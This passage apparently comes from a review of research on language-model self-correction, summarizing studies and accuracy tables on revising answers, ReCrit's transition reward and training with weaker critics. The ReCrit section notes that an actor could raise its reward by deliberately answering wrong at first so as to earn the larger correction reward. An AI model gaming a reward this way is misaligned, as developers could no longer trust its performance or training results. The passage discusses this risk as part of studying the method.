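A developer can also try to predict which answers to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to do this from features of the first response, such as the model's confidence. On the reading test, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, another model reached only 56.1% with the classifier, compared with 83.7% when it revised everything. Zhang calls these results exploratory. It is safer to measure $r$ and $d$ first, on a sample with known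 answers, and to keep the first answer if the formula predicts a loss.

### Self-correction without outside information

The best-known evidence against self-correction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked models to review their own answers and try again, with no tools or outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

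Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on the same word problems.

GPT-4 got 191 of 200 answers right at first and 183 right after one round. Reitich works out that it must have changed between 8 and 17 answers from right to wrong, depending on how many of the nine wrong answers it corrected.

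Huang and colleagues also argued that self-correction should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computing. On word problems, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

Newer models often do gain from a second look. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task and found an overall improvement on each. The table compares satisfiability problems with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The figures are percentages of all questions:

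| | Satisfiability: repaired | Satisfiability: spoiled | BBEH: repaired | BBEH: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Solutions to satisfiability problems are easy to check, which may be why the models rarely abandoned a right one. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones and ended up slightly less accurate overall. The average gain was larger on BBEH tasks where two model judges had rated the answers easier to verify.

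These results narrow the 2023 conclusion but don't overturn it. Huang and colleagues found that models could not tell whether their own answers were right, and the largest gains since then are on tasks where they can tell. Gemini 3 Pro had little room to improve, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a majority vote, so they don't answer the objection about compute.

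### ReCrit: rewarding the transition

The revision rewards described earlier train the critic and usually leave the actor unchanged. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, instead train the actor to respond better to criticism. The actor answers a science question, receives a comment and answers again. Its reward depends on both answers:

| Transition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Repaired | 1.0 |
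| Kept | 0.6 |
| Still wrong | −0.1 |
| Spoiled | −1.0 |

ReCrit's comments are fixed templates that contain no information about the question. Some challenge the answer, some support it, and some neutrally ask for a check, such as "Can you verify your reasoning?" Mixing the three keeps the actor from learning that a challenge always means it should change its answer. ReCrit trains an actor to re-examine its work when prompted, but doesn't test whether it can use a detailed critique or resist a persuasive false one.

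An ordinary reward for the final answer is the same whether the actor corrects a wrong first answer or keeps a correct one. ReCrit gives a larger reward for the correction, so an actor could in principle increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. ReCrit applies the reward mainly to the second response, which should limit this, and first-answer accuracy changed little.

These are the averages for Qwen3.5-4B on benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science, as percentages of all questions:

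| | First answer right | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 40.5 |
| ReCrit | 37.9 | 19.1 | 5.5 | 51.5 |

ReCrit made the actor change its answers much more often, in both directions. The actor corrected 31% of its wrong answers and spoiled 15% of its right ones, up from about 4% before training. Those rates raise accuracy for an actor that starts at 38%, but by the formula above they would lower it for one that starts above about 68%.

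Part of the gain came from a separate model of the same size, which reads the question and the actor's candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final answer. In a test with the larger Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy after criticism was 45.4% before training, 53.0% with ReCrit's training alone and 55.6% with the extra model. The extra model also raised the share of spoiled answers from 1.7% to 4.6%. The reward therefore accounts for only part of the gap between ReCrit and ordinary GRPO, although in the same test a final-answer reward alone produced no improvement.

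### Learning from a weaker critic

If the actor is stronger than any available critic, the critic may not be able to solve the problem or judge the answer reliably. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weaker critic can still help by pointing out something to reconsider, such as a missing condition. They had the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini criticize answers from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. After Phi-4 revised its answers, its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

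To see how much the critiques mattered, the researchers gave Phi-4 16 attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. In two versions, they reused one critique for all 16 attempts. The "best" was one that had led to a repair and the "worst" one that had led to a spoiled answer, where such a critique existed:

| | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
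| A critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best critique reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Worst critique reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

A bad critique erased the benefit on science questions, but on following instructions Phi-4 improved by about ten points even with the worst critiques, so most of that gain probably came from having a second try. Testing Phi-4 when it revises without any critique would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include that.

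The researchers then trained the stronger model to do without the critic. Each round of training had these steps:

1. The stronger model wrote eight answers to each question, and the weaker model criticized each one.
2. The stronger model revised each answer using the critique.
3. An outcome filter kept only critiques that had led to a right answer, and a relevance filter removed those that were not useful advice on the original answer.
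4. A frozen copy of the stronger model read the remaining critiques. Training moved the model's word probabilities, without the critique, toward those of the copy that could see it.

The outcome filter needs known answers or an automatic check, so the method does not yet solve the problem that motivates it, which is supervising a model on questions whose answers nobody can confirm. The relevance filter could work without known answers, but a relevant critique can still be wrong. The outcome filter also keeps a critique if the first answer was already right and the revision preserved it, so passing the filter doesn't show that the critique helped.

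Phi-4's average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. The science result, for a different pair of models, is less convincing. Qwen3-4B, trained with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% on 121 questions, then fell back to 39.3%. Choosing the peak requires the answers to those questions, so the peak figure probably overstates the gain. A developer who can run the outcome filter could also train directly on the known answers, but the main results don't compare the method with doing that.
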